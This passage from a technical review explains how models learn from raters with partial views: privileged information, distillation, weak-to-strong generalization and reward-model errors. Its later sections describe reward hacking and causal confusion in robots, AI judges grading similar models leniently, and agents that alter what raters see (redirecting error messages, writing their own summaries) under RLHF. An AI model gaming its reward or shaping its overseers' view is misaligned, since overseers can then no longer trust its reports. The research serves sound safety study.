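The speed-up is much less certain without the oracle. The bound for SVM+ has one part that shrinks like $1/n$ and another that depends on how fast training finds the right formula for slack. The second part ordinarily shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives no speed-up. To do better, the teacher has to find an $x^*$ that determines an example's difficulty by an unusually simple rule, and Vapnik and Izmailov only conjecture that a very good teacher will find one.

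Determining how simple the rule must be proved harder than expected. Theorists measure the flexibility of a family of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, gave conditions for fast learning with a more general method. Their proofs relied on the claim that the dimension of the joint problem is the sum of the dimensions for $x$ and $x^*$. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found a counterexample in which two families of dimension $d$ combine to give $3d$. They then showed that, for the version they studied, the worst-case guarantee can beat ordinary learning only if the dimension for $x^*$ is at most about 2.25 times the dimension for $x$. This excludes some of the most appealing uses, such as using sharp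 images to train a model that will have to work from blurry ones. Privileged information might still make the best rule easier to compute, a possibility they did not analyze.

### Generalized distillation

In *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) proposed a three-step method that works with any kind of model. It borrows from distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's probabilities.

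1. Train a teacher $f_t$ to predict $y$ from $x^*$.
2. Turn its scores into soft labels, $s_i = \sigma(f_t(x_i^*)/T)$. The function $\sigma$ converts scores to probabilities, and the temperature $T$ controls how far they spread out. Scores of 2 and 0 become 88% and 12% at $T = 1$, and 62% and 38% at $T = 4$.
3. Train a student $f_s$ on $x$ with both kinds of label:

$$\min_{f_s} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i, \sigma(f_s(x_i))\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(s_i, \sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)\Big]$$

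Here $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from a label, and $\lambda$ sets how much the student imitates the teacher. Unlike a yes-or-no label, a soft label can show that a case was a close call.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues tried this on artificial data with 50 features and 200 training examples. The figures are percentages of new cases classified correctly.

| Privileged information | Teacher | Plain student | Distilled student |
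|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary, when labels are noisy | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| A noise-free copy of the features | 90 | 68 | 70 |
| The three features that matter, the same in every example | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| The three features that matter, different in each example | 96 | 55 | 56 |

The student can learn to ignore the other 47 features when the same three always matter. If the three change from example to example, the teacher does very well but the student gains almost nothing from it. Lopez-Paz and colleagues point out that their student could learn only linear boundaries, and the right answer isn't a linear function of $x$. But a more flexible student couldn't have done much better, because they picked the three features at random for each example and $x$ doesn't show which ones they picked. The noise-free copy fails for a similar reason. Seeing clean features in training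 doesn't help the student remove fresh noise later.

Even the successes depend on having little data. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, reran the first experiment with larger training sets. The plain student rose from 87% at 200 examples to 94% at 1,000, and by 2,000 it matched the distilled student at 95%. In other experiments, they could close the gap by training the plain model for longer or by replacing the privileged information with a constant, so the information can't have been what helped. On four real data sets, including ones from online shopping and health care, the leading methods did no better than a model without privileged information. They conclude that nobody has solid evidence that knowledge transfers from $x^*$ to the student. That seems slightly too harsh on the small-data results, since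 Lopez-Paz and colleagues had predicted that the benefit would fade with more data, but it is a fair warning to anyone expecting large gains.

### Potential and realization

*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest theory, which separates two questions that earlier work had conflated. The potential of the information is how much better a model could be if it always had $x^*$, and its realization is how much of that advantage remains when $x^*$ is taken away. In the last row of the table, the potential was 41 points and the realization was 1.

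PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the error of a weighted collection of candidate models, starting from weights $\pi$ fixed before anyone sees the data. Write $r(h)$ for the training error of candidate $h$. The central quantity is

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\big[e^{-\lambda r(h)}\big]$$

which is large when many of the candidates fit the training data well. ($\lambda$ is now a constant that sets how strongly training error counts.) Let $Z^*$ be the same quantity for candidates that may use $x^*$. If $\log Z^* - \log Z$ is positive, the guarantee for a model that always has the privileged information is tighter than the guarantee for one that never does. If the difference also exceeds $\lambda$ times the training error that removing $x^*$ adds, the model that people can actually deploy has the tighter guarantee as well.

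Developers can in principle compute all this from training data before choosing a model. In one test, on two overlapping clusters with eight training points, the difference in $\log Z$ correlated at 0.91 with the actual gain. However, tighter guarantees don't ensure smaller errors, and the guarantees don't strictly apply to the error measures used in the experiments. In both experiments, the model's parameters carried over unchanged when $x^*$ became unavailable, so the results provide little evidence about the harder problem of realization.

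### When the label comes from the poorer view

Oversight with unseen cues reverses the arrangement, because the student now has more information than the rater. The student's view $x$ consists of $v$, which the rater can also use, and $u$, the unseen cue. The label now comes from the rater, who bases it on $v$, rather than from nature.

With unlimited data and the usual ways of scoring errors, a flexible enough model learns the average label for each $x$. If the rater's label depends only on $v$ and on random slips unrelated to $u$, then

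$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid v, u] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid v]$$

Suppose a radiologist labels every knee with a normal joint space healthy, but a texture in the bone would reveal disease in a fifth of those knees. The labels don't depend on the texture, so training doesn't teach the model to use it. The model can average out the radiologist's random errors, but it will still call all of these diseased knees healthy. Real models learn from finite data and often bring knowledge from earlier training, so they can do better or worse than this.

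The theorems about learning rates still hold under the reversal, because they bound a model's error against whatever process produced the labels, and their proofs don't require the labels to be true. If the radiologist also explained each grade, the explanations could serve as $x^*$, and the model might need fewer films to learn what the radiologist would write, which is the wrong target.

The analysis of distillation survives too, but with a less comforting meaning. Lopez-Paz and colleagues split the student's excess error into two parts:

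$$R(f_s) - R(f) = \big[R(f_s) - R(f_t)\big] + \big[R(f_t) - R(f)\big]$$

where $R$ is the error rate and $f$ is the true rule. The first bracket is the student's shortfall against the teacher, and the second is the teacher's against the truth. In the standard framework, more examples shrink both. If the teacher is a rater with a partial view, the second bracket is largely rater error, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't reduce it. This doesn't prove that the student can't beat the rater, since the first bracket can be negative. But the method loses its safety valve. Developers who distrusted the teacher could lower $\lambda$ and rely on the true labels, and now there are none to rely on.

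A teacher who follows a simple rule in $x^*$ is easy to learn from. But a rater with few cues may also follow a simple rule, which makes the rater's mistakes easy to copy.

The use of $x^*$ to flag unreliable labels carries over best. For example, $x^*$ could record who the rater was, how long they took, or whether the image loaded properly. Sharoni and Sabato mention labels from crowdworkers as a natural case. In their second experiment, Bokov and colleagues corrupted training labels near the boundary between two classes and gave the learner a rough measure of how near each example was to that boundary. Accuracy on the true labels improved, but the improvement shrank as the measure got noisier. Results with real annotators are worse. Provodin and colleagues found that a method built to discount careless annotators did not account for the noise in their labels.

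Flagging also requires a visible sign that a label is doubtful, and a radiologist won't hesitate over a texture they can't perceive. Sharmanska and colleagues' assumption that what is hard for the teacher is hard for the student does not hold here. The diseased knees look easy to the radiologist, who labels them wrongly, and would be easy for a model that used the texture.

Realization is no longer a problem, because the model keeps its fuller view when it is used. The measure of potential fails most clearly. If developers used the rater's labels to calculate it for a cue the rater cannot see, it would measure how well the cue predicts those labels. For the bone texture, the result would be near zero or below, however much the texture revealed about the knee.

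### When raters know what the model cannot

Raters can also have information that never reaches the model, like the social worker who learned things over the phone. Call it $z$. The model then learns a blend of the labels that raters would give under every possible $z$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz$$

For a grade on an X-ray, this may be a sensible compromise. It works badly when $y$ is a written answer.

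John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley that this mismatch is one source of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. Suppose someone writing example answers for a chatbot is asked when a certain bridge opened, looks it up and writes "1931". If the model has no information about the bridge, the example can teach it to answer such questions with a year, but not how to work out the right one. Asked about another unfamiliar bridge, the model spreads its probability over many plausible years and replies with one of them, stated as flatly as the original and probably wrong. To write a good example, the person would have to know what the model knows. Writing "I don't know" when the model could have answered teaches it to withhold answers it could give.

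Experiments on mathematical reasoning show a similar effect between two copies of one model. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes the method, on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher and student share the same parameters but only the teacher's prompt contains the privileged information. The student attempts a problem. The teacher, whose prompt includes a worked solution, assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

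In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better-informed teacher produces a better student. Given eight tries at each of 725 competition problems, their model solved 76% unaided and 96% with the solution in its prompt. With a plan or a list of subproblems, it solved 99%. Yet the students that learned from these teachers scored 56%, 56% and 63% on a separate competition, against 66% for the reported baseline. That competition has only 30 problems, so the smallest drop is about one problem. More tellingly, the students referred to "the given solution" when no one had given them one.

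The researchers then looked at the places where teacher and student disagreed strongly, and let the teacher continue for a few tokens. In a run where the privileged information was an outline of the solution, 507 continuations explicitly mentioned the outline and 64 pointed to a mistake. At those places, the teacher was mostly passing on its dependence on the outline. To fix this, the researchers showed the teacher only the steps the student had already reached and the ones that came next. They also gave less weight to advice that the student's own probabilities made either obvious or extremely unlikely. Across four competitions, students trained this way solved 72.5% of problems within eight tries, 6.7 percentage points more than with the standard method.

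*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) also found that giving a model the solution does not necessarily make it better at choosing helpful continuations. It started from points where a model had gone wrong and compared continuations chosen by the model itself with ones chosen by a copy that had the solution. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the copy's choices led to a correct answer 5.7 percentage points more often. The difference was 0.7 points at 4 billion parameters and −1.2 at 8 billion. Only the difference for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was reliable.

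Hidden information distorts preferences in a different way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's circumstances. Suppose reply A recommends peanut butter and reply B recommends oatmeal. Nine in ten raters slightly prefer A, which is 1 point better for them than B. The tenth is allergic to peanuts, which makes A 100 points worse. On average A is 9.1 points worse, but it wins 90% of comparisons, so the standard reward model scores it about 2.2 points higher.

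Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under hidden context, standard preference learning in effect ranks replies by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking, known in voting theory as the Borda count, ignores how much each rater cares. They suggest learning a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. Developers can then treat a wide range as a warning that something outside the text influenced the raters.

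### Giving raters more than anyone will have in use

The same blending can also help. Suppose the radiologist grades each knee film with an MRI of the same knee available, and the model receives only the film. If the bone texture correlates with what the MRI shows, it now predicts the label, and the model can learn to use it even though the radiologist still can't see it. In much the same way, the model trained on patients' own pain scores found signs that radiologists had missed. This doesn't require SVM+ or soft labels. The extra information is in the label itself, so Provodin and colleagues' doubts about passing it through a side channel don't apply.

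The raters' extra knowledge has to leave some trace in what the model receives. Otherwise it is wasted, much as in the experiment where the relevant features changed every time. With written answers it can even do harm, as the bridge example shows.

For this reason it is safer to give raters privileged information for judging answers than for writing them. A rater with the date of the bridge in hand can award 1 point for a correct year, take away $c$ points for a wrong one, and give 0 for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is $p$, guessing pays only when

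$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the model does best to answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The rater needs to know the correct answer but not what the model knows. Schulman favored reinforcement learning over example answers partly for this reason.

The self-distillation review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes privileged information as a mixture of understanding that the student can use and a shortcut tied to one reference answer. Some researchers measure the shortcut's influence by giving a teacher the answer without the problem, then subtract it. Others give the teacher the criteria for a good answer instead of a solution, so it can approve several lines of reasoning. For advice and plans, which have no answer key, raters can sometimes wait to see the outcome before judging.

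## When a better-informed model corrects its raters and when it copies their mistakes

A model trained on a rater's labels is sometimes more accurate than the rater. This depends mainly on whether the model can predict when the rater will be wrong, so two groups of raters with the same error rate can produce very different models.

### Raters who are right 80% of the time

Suppose radiologists label 100 knee films only as having arthritis or not, and they mislabel 20. The model can determine each knee's true condition from the pixels, and it has enough training data that it learns to give the answer most likely to match the label.

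Suppose the radiologists' errors are random and equally likely on every film. Each label then has an 80% chance of being right, whatever the model detects in the film, so the model predicts the labels best by giving the correct answer. After training, it is right on all 100 films and agrees with the radiologists on 80.

Now suppose the radiologists mislabel exactly the 20 films on which the detector has left a faint streak across the joint. The model can detect the streak, so it best predicts their labels by giving the correct answer on clean films and the wrong one on streaked films. After training, its labels match the radiologists' on all 100 films and are correct on 80.

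A developer who compares models on held-out labels from these radiologists will choose the wrong one. A model that always gives the true answer would score 80%, while the one that copies the radiologists' mistakes would score 100%.

In one intermediate case, the streak appears on half the films and misleads the radiologists on 40% of those, so they still mislabel 20 films in 100. The label on a streaked film is right 60% of the time, so the truth is still the best guess of the label.

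| When the radiologists err | Model is correct | Model agrees with radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| At random, on 20% of films | 100% | 80% |
| On every streaked film (20% of films) | 80% | 100% |
| On 40% of streaked films (half of all films) | 100% | 80% |

The last row is harmless if the model gives only yes-or-no answers, but a model that outputs probabilities will be certain about the clean films and only 60% sure about the streaked ones. This matters for reward models because chatbots are trained on their scores. Suppose raters compare a good chatbot reply with a bad one. In half the comparisons, the bad reply sounds more confident, and raters choose it 40% of the time. In the other half, they choose it 2% of the time. Under the usual formula for reward models, a reply that raters prefer with probability $p$ scores $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ points higher than the other. The good reply leads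 by 3.9 points normally and by 0.4 when the bad one sounds more confident, so a confident tone is worth 3.5 points. The reward model still ranks every pair correctly, but a chatbot trained on its scores would earn nearly as much for sounding confident as for being better.

Labelers tend to make predictable errors when they cannot see a cue. A model that detects both the joint space and the bone texture can predict which diseased knees the radiologist will call healthy, as it can with the streak.

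### Two views of one case

Slips are harmless in this example because, once the truth is fixed, they are unrelated to anything the model can detect. Statisticians call this conditional independence. In 1998, Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell based a method called co-training on it. They wanted to identify course home pages among university web pages using very few labels. They described each page in two ways, by the words on it and by the words in the links pointing to it. They trained one classifier on each description and had each label new pages for the other. They proved that if the two descriptions are independent given the right category, and the category can be learned from noisy labels, then even a poor classifier using one description is enough to train an accurate classifier on the other without more human labels.

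A rater can play the part of the poor classifier. Let the rater judge from a view $v$ and the model from a different view $u$. The rater wrongly calls a fraction $\alpha$ of healthy knees arthritic and a fraction $\beta$ of arthritic knees healthy. If $u$ and $v$ are independent given the truth, then

$$P(Y = 1 \mid u) = \alpha + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, P(Y^* = 1 \mid u)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, a film that implies a 90% chance of disease gets a score of 0.64, and one that implies a 20% chance gets 0.22. The scores are closer together than the probabilities, but they rank the films correctly whenever $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1. The model can therefore learn to use bone texture from the labels of a doctor who has only felt the knee and never looked at a film.

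The earlier result, that labels based on $v$ don't teach a model to use $u$, applies to a model that also has $v$. So adding everything the rater sees to a model's inputs can make it worse at finding the truth.

Real cases rarely satisfy the assumption of two separate views. Mild arthritis is hard for a doctor to feel and faint on X-ray film, so the doctor's errors cluster on the films that are hardest for the model. A reward model and its raters read the same replies, so their views are hardly separate.

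### How much of the error gets through

Most students can represent some of a rater's errors but not others. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact formula for what happens when training minimizes squared error and the student is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as a new last layer on a frozen network.

Write the truth as $f$ and the rater's labels as $g = f + e$, so $e$ is the rater error. Training picks the function closest to $g$ among those the student can represent. This is a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. Call it $P$. The student ends up at $Pg = Pf + Pe$. Write $\|\cdot\|^2$ for the average square over all cases. What lies in the plane is at right angles to what the student leaves out, so the squared errors add:

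$$\text{student's risk} = \underbrace{\|f - Pf\|^2}_{A} + \|Pe\|^2$$

$A$ is the part of the truth that the student can't represent, and $\|Pe\|^2$ is the part of the rater's error that it can. The rater's own risk is $\|Pe\|^2 + \|e - Pe\|^2$. Both risks include $\|Pe\|^2$, so the student beats the rater when $\|e - Pe\|^2$, the part of the rater's error that the student can't represent, is larger than $A$.

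For the streaked films, a score of +1 means arthritis and −1 means a healthy knee. The radiologists are wrong on 20% of these films and each mistake has a squared error of 4, so their risk is 0.8. A student that can't detect the streak learns to output 0.6 times the true score, which gives it the right sign on every film and a risk of 0.16. A student that can combine the streak with the signs of disease reproduces the radiologists' labels exactly, so its risk is 0.8, five times as high.

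Perceiving more can help a model, and the formula gives the exact condition. Let $h$ be the part of a new cue that the student's existing features don't already predict, scaled so that its average square is 1. Adding the cue lowers $A$ by $\langle f, h\rangle^2$ and raises $\|Pe\|^2$ by $\langle e, h\rangle^2$, where the brackets mean the average product over all cases. The cue helps if $h$ tracks the truth more closely than it tracks the rater's error. If the labels are unrelated to $h$, then $\langle f, h\rangle + \langle e, h\rangle = 0$ and the gain and loss cancel exactly, as happens with the bone texture when the model also has the radiologist's view.

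When $A$ is zero, the student's improvement over the rater equals its average squared disagreement with the labels, a result that Li and Cai credit to Charikar and colleagues (2024). For the student that can't detect the streak, this disagreement is 0.64, which is 0.8 minus 0.16. Validation on rater labels counts this disagreement as failure. Nobody can check that $A$ is zero without knowing the truth.

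The rater's accuracy also doesn't determine whether the student corrects the rater's mistakes or copies them. Li and Cai prove that for a given $\|e\|^2$ the student's risk can be anywhere from $A$ to $A + \|e\|^2$, provided there is enough room both inside and outside what the student can represent. Their formula assumes unlimited data and doesn't cover training that changes a network's internal features, which is how developers usually adapt large models.

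### Small models supervising large ones

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model becomes more accurate than the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from. The best-known tests are in OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), which used small language models in place of human raters. The experiments date from 2023, and the strongest model tested, GPT-4, is now far out of date, but much later work follows the same design.

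They trained a small model on true labels and used it to label new cases. They trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally they trained the larger model on true labels to find its ceiling, and calculated

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

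| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Reinforcing the student's own confident answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Working up through models of intermediate size helped, mostly for the larger students |
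| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the ratings, added roughly 10 to 20 points |

Student models outperformed their supervisors on almost every task, which is encouraging. But their results were weakest on reward modeling, the task most similar to how developers use raters.

Burns and colleagues think the large models mostly knew the tasks already, so the labels only had to show them which task to do. The students may also have seen the answers in their training text, but a test with images makes it less likely that this fully explains the results. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that got 57% of the test pictures right, labeled pictures to train a student. The student was built on features that a newer network had learned without labels. It got 64% right, compared with 75% when it was trained on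 true labels.

The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is surprising because they have more capacity to fit those errors. The team suspects that language models have trouble fitting each other's errors. Human errors may be much easier to predict for a model trained on vast amounts of human writing, in which case these results are too optimistic about models supervised by human raters.

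Burns and colleagues tested this by changing the kind of error while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same, as in the example of the streaked films. On a set of science questions, they built a supervisor that used only some of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student barely improved on it. When they randomly flipped true labels until the labels were as inaccurate as that supervisor, the student became much more accurate than its labels. On other tasks, they put all the errors on the longest questions, and students learned these errors far faster than they learned a small model's errors.

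In the most extreme version of the experiment, every question included a sentence stating the supervisor's answer. The labels were as accurate as before, but the student could now read them in the question. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 5% with the remedy that reinforces confident answers. This is the clearest evidence that predictable errors are the problem. Chatbot users often state their own opinion in a question, which gives a reward model a weaker version of the same cue.

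### Training for too long

Students also copied more of their supervisors' mistakes the longer they trained. On the ChatGPT comparisons, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy rose and then fell within its first pass through the data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap there and 15 on the language benchmarks, but Burns and colleagues needed the true labels to find the peak.

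Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, explain the rise and fall with a very simple kind of network. The student learns each pattern in its labels at that pattern's own speed $\psi$, and after training for a time $t$ it has absorbed a fraction

$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

Suppose the truth is a pattern the student learns at speed 1, and the teacher's errors are patterns it learns at speed 0.01. At time 5 the student has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the errors. By time 500 it has also learned 99% of the errors. In this analysis, a student that trains forever ends up with its teacher's error, and even stopping at the best time can't bring its error below the square of the teacher's. If the teacher misses 10% of the variation in the truth, the student misses at least 1%.

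Stopping training early helps only if the model learns the errors in its labels more slowly than the truth. That is plausible when the labels come from a small model whose mistakes are scattered, but much less plausible when raters favor long answers, since length is about the simplest pattern in a text.

A strong model can learn to use a cue that its weak supervisor can't. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes artificial images in which some signs of the right answer are easy to learn, like a dog's face, and others are hard, like its tail. The weak model can use only faces, so it guesses at random when a picture shows just a tail. But it labels most pictures with both correctly, and from these the strong model learns to recognize a dog by its tail alone. With plenty of data, the strong model reaches almost no error on new pictures while still disagreeing with many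 of its training labels. When the researchers kept training it until it fit every label, its error rose back to about the weak model's.

A model could in principle extend its use of the knee texture in the same way, from films that also show a narrowed joint to films that don't. But the weak model's guesses about tails are random, so they don't count against the tail. The radiologist labels every film with the texture and a normal joint space "healthy", and those labels count directly against the texture.

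Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They prove that plain training on weak labels always leaves the student with either the errors in the labels or its own unwanted starting habits. The theorem is less general than it sounds, because the proof assumes each prompt is fitted separately to a single noisy label, so random errors cannot average out across prompts as they do for the knee films.

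Their alternative is to show the strong model some of the weak answers as examples, have it write its own answer to each prompt, and train it on those answers. In one demonstration, they wanted GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate. A weaker model answered in pirate talk but said that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. Given other pirate answers as examples, GPT-3.5 kept the pirate talk and correctly named Paul Newman. This works when the strong model can identify the mistakes as mistakes. If every example contained the same mistake, the strong model might well treat it as part of the request.

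### Supervisors that err like their students

Which of a supervisor's errors a student learns depends on the student, so the same supervisor can be good for one student and useless for another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Correcting for accuracy matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance.

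One experiment paired four small supervisors with three larger students on 15 language tasks. The more alike the two models were beforehand, the less the student gained from training. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models weakened this correlation from −0.85 to −0.35. On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy, learned from supervisors that scored 79.2%, and finished at 82.5%. With true labels, they would have reached 86.3%.

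The team also split the test questions by which models answered them correctly. The weakly supervised student correctly answered 72% of the questions that its supervisor got wrong and a student trained on true labels got right. It correctly answered 42% of the questions that its supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong. So the weakly supervised students corrected most of the supervisor errors that students trained on true labels avoided, and they also learned some correct answers that only their supervisors could teach them.

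Similarity also biases evaluation. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade other models' answers without an answer key, and every judge graded models that resembled it more leniently. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge rated the worse model higher, as happens when models are scored against the radiologists' labels on the streaked films.

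Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. If that is still true of current models, using one AI to supervise another will become less helpful just as people come to depend on it more. The evidence is only correlational, since nobody knows how to make a model less like another without also making it worse.

### When the mix of cases changes

A supervisor's errors can also depend on the cases it learned from. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of bird photographs, shows most water birds against water and most land birds against land, with 5% mismatched. A model trained on it tends to judge birds partly by the background, so it makes mistakes on the mismatched ones. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines what happens when such a model labels photographs for a stronger student.

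Write $\eta_\ell$ for the share of mismatched cases in the supervisor's training data, $\eta_u$ for their share in the data it labels for the student, and $\eta_t$ for their share in the test. In the simplest version of the theory, the student has plenty of data and represents backgrounds in a way unrelated to the supervisor's. The two errors are then proportional to

$$\text{supervisor: } p + (\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 R \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2 R$$

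where $p$ is one more than the number of background features the supervisor uses, and $R$ measures how distinct the typical and mismatched backgrounds are. Let $p = 2$, $R = 20$, and half the test cases be mismatched. If the supervisor learned from data with 40% mismatched cases and labels data with the same share, its error is 2.2 and the student's is 1. If it labels data with only 10% mismatched cases, the student's error rises to 2.8, and training on the supervisor's labels has made things worse. The supervisor's background errors average out over the mix of cases it learned from. Over a different mix they leave a residue, which the student learns.

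When the supervisor had learned from lopsided data, giving the student a balanced set of photographs reduced its gain on all four image collections that Liu and colleagues tested. This matters in practice because most developers would balance the data by instinct.

They also found a partial fix that doesn't require knowing which cases are mismatched. After the first round of training, they retrained the student only on the cases it was most confident about, with a milder penalty for disagreeing with the labels. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. One reason it works is that, when the supervisor's data were lopsided and the student's were balanced, the confident cases included fewer mismatched ones, which moved the mix back toward what the supervisor had learned from. Despite this shift, accuracy on the worst-served group also generally improved.

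### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

A reward model can fail badly even when its labels contain no errors. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between attempts by simulated robots. A program, rather than human raters, used the task's true score to choose the better attempt in each pair. The team then trained new robots on the learned rewards.

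| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded attempt brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front. The spoon's distance to the mouth and its front-to-back position therefore predicted the comparisons about equally well, and the reward model learned the position. The score it gave kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Researchers call this causal confusion, which means mistaking something that merely accompanies success for success itself.

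Extra cues made a reward model worse in a task where a robot had to reach for a target. The true score depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received the angles and speeds of the arm's joints. High speed happened to go with slightly better scores in the recorded attempts, so the robot folded its arm and spun. Performance improved drastically when the researchers removed the irrelevant features. A model with richer perception can pick up more of these accidental correlations.

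Tien and colleagues also made the simulated preferences less consistent. Accuracy on held-back comparisons stayed high, but the robots' performance collapsed. In one case, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behavior than one with 98.5%. In the knee example, which suggests that random errors are harmless, the model had unlimited data and saw only the kinds of film it had trained on. Training a robot against a reward, however, takes it into situations that nobody compared, where small flaws in the reward can matter a lot.

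Hiding a relevant cue from the reward model hurt performance as much as adding irrelevant ones. When the reward model had no information about the food on the spoon, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot itself didn't need that information, since it succeeded 99% of the time without it when given the true reward.

### What a few true answers add

Developers often have labels from several raters but no true answers. Li and Cai prove that it can be impossible to tell from the labels alone which raters to learn from, however many cases the raters label.

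In their example, three coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, describe each case, and each is either +1 or −1. Rater 1 gives the label $2u + z + v$ and rater 2 gives $-2u + z - v$. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The truth is either $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ or its negative. The squared errors are as follows.

| Truth | Rater 1 | Student of rater 1 | Rater 2 | Student of rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
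| $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

A developer can observe only the cases, both sets of labels and both trained students, and these are identical in the two rows. Training on rater 1's labels gives better results than using those labels directly in one row and worse results in the other. The best mixture gives rater 1 a weight of 5/8 in one row and 3/8 in the other. Without true answers, no method is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at deciding whether training helps.

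The same difficulty arises whenever raters share an error. Adding any quantity to the truth and subtracting it from every rater's error leaves all the labels unchanged, so comparing raters can show where they differ but not what they all get wrong. Some popular methods estimate each rater's reliability from how often the raters agree, but they assume that the errors are independent given the truth, which is also the assumption behind co-training.

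Fortunately, a few true answers go a long way. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ true answers for randomly chosen cases, the expected cost of choosing imperfect weights is at most

$$\frac{s^2 (m - 1)}{n}$$

where $s^2$ bounds the average square of the true answers. For answers of +1 or −1, $s^2$ is 1, so 400 true answers are enough to weigh five supervisors with an expected cost of at most 0.01. The size of the student doesn't enter into it. Li and Cai have checked their results only on synthetic data.

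For the streaked knees, even fewer would be enough. A model that copies the radiologists is wrong on one film in five, so it would have only about a 1% chance of getting 20 randomly chosen films all right. A developer who had both the copying model and a truthful one could tell them apart with the true answer for a single film on which they disagree.

Random checks work poorly for rare problems. If the streak appeared on 1% of films, a random sample of 100 would contain no streaked films 37% of the time. The true answers also have to come from a source independent of the raters, as the CT reports were for the chest X-rays.

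## Training a model to please a rater with a partial view

Unlike a model that grades knee X-rays, an agent can often change what its rater sees, for example by redirecting an error message or writing its own summary of the work. Its actions then affect both how well the task goes and how much the rater learns about it.

RLHF makes rater error more dangerous because it pushes the agent toward situations where its raters overrate it, even if those situations were rare when training began.

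### Rewarding how the work looks

Lang and colleagues worked out what standard RLHF does when the rater sees only part of what happened. Let $s$ be everything that happens in one run of a task, and let $G(s)$ be its return, the total value of the run by the rater's standards. The rater sees only an observation $o$, such as a log, and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, which assigns a probability to each run that could have produced it. The rater tends to choose whichever of two logs has the higher expected return under this belief. The probability of that choice follows the usual reward-model formula, with expected returns in place of scores.

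Standard RLHF treats each choice as a verdict on the whole run, although the rater judged only the log. Suppose a given run always produces the same log and developers have unlimited comparisons. The reward model then learns, up to a constant,

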